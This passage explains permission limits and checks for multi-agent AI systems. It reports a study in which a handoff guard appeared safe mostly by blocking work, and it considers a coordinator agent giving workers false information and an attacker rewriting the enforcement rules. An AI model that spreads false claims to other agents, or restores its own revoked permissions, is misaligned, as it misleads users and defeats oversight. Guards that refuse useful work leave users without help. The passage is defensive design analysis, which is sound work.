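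Limits that are too strict can stop legitimate work. Xie and colleagues tested a guard that worked out which agents could pass control to which others, and rejected any other handoff. It kept the false claim out of the final result in 76% of runs, but in 60% of runs it did so without giving the user anything useful. Only 16% of runs were both safe and usable, so much of the apparent protection may have come from stopping the work. Limits on payments or emails affect fewer steps, so they may interrupt a research job less often.

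Permission limits also don't check whether a message is true. A coordinator with no access to money could still give all five workers the wrong tax date. A builder worried about both problems needs limits on actions and checks on claims.

The software that enforces the limits could also fail. If it crashes and blocks every purchase, the workers can still search free sources and write their reports, so this does less damage than losing the coordinator. If an attacker changes the software's rules, the coordinator could regain every permission. The builder can reduce this risk by having an outside service also enforce the most important limits. For example, a prepaid card with €500 on it would cap the loss even if both the coordinator and the software failed.
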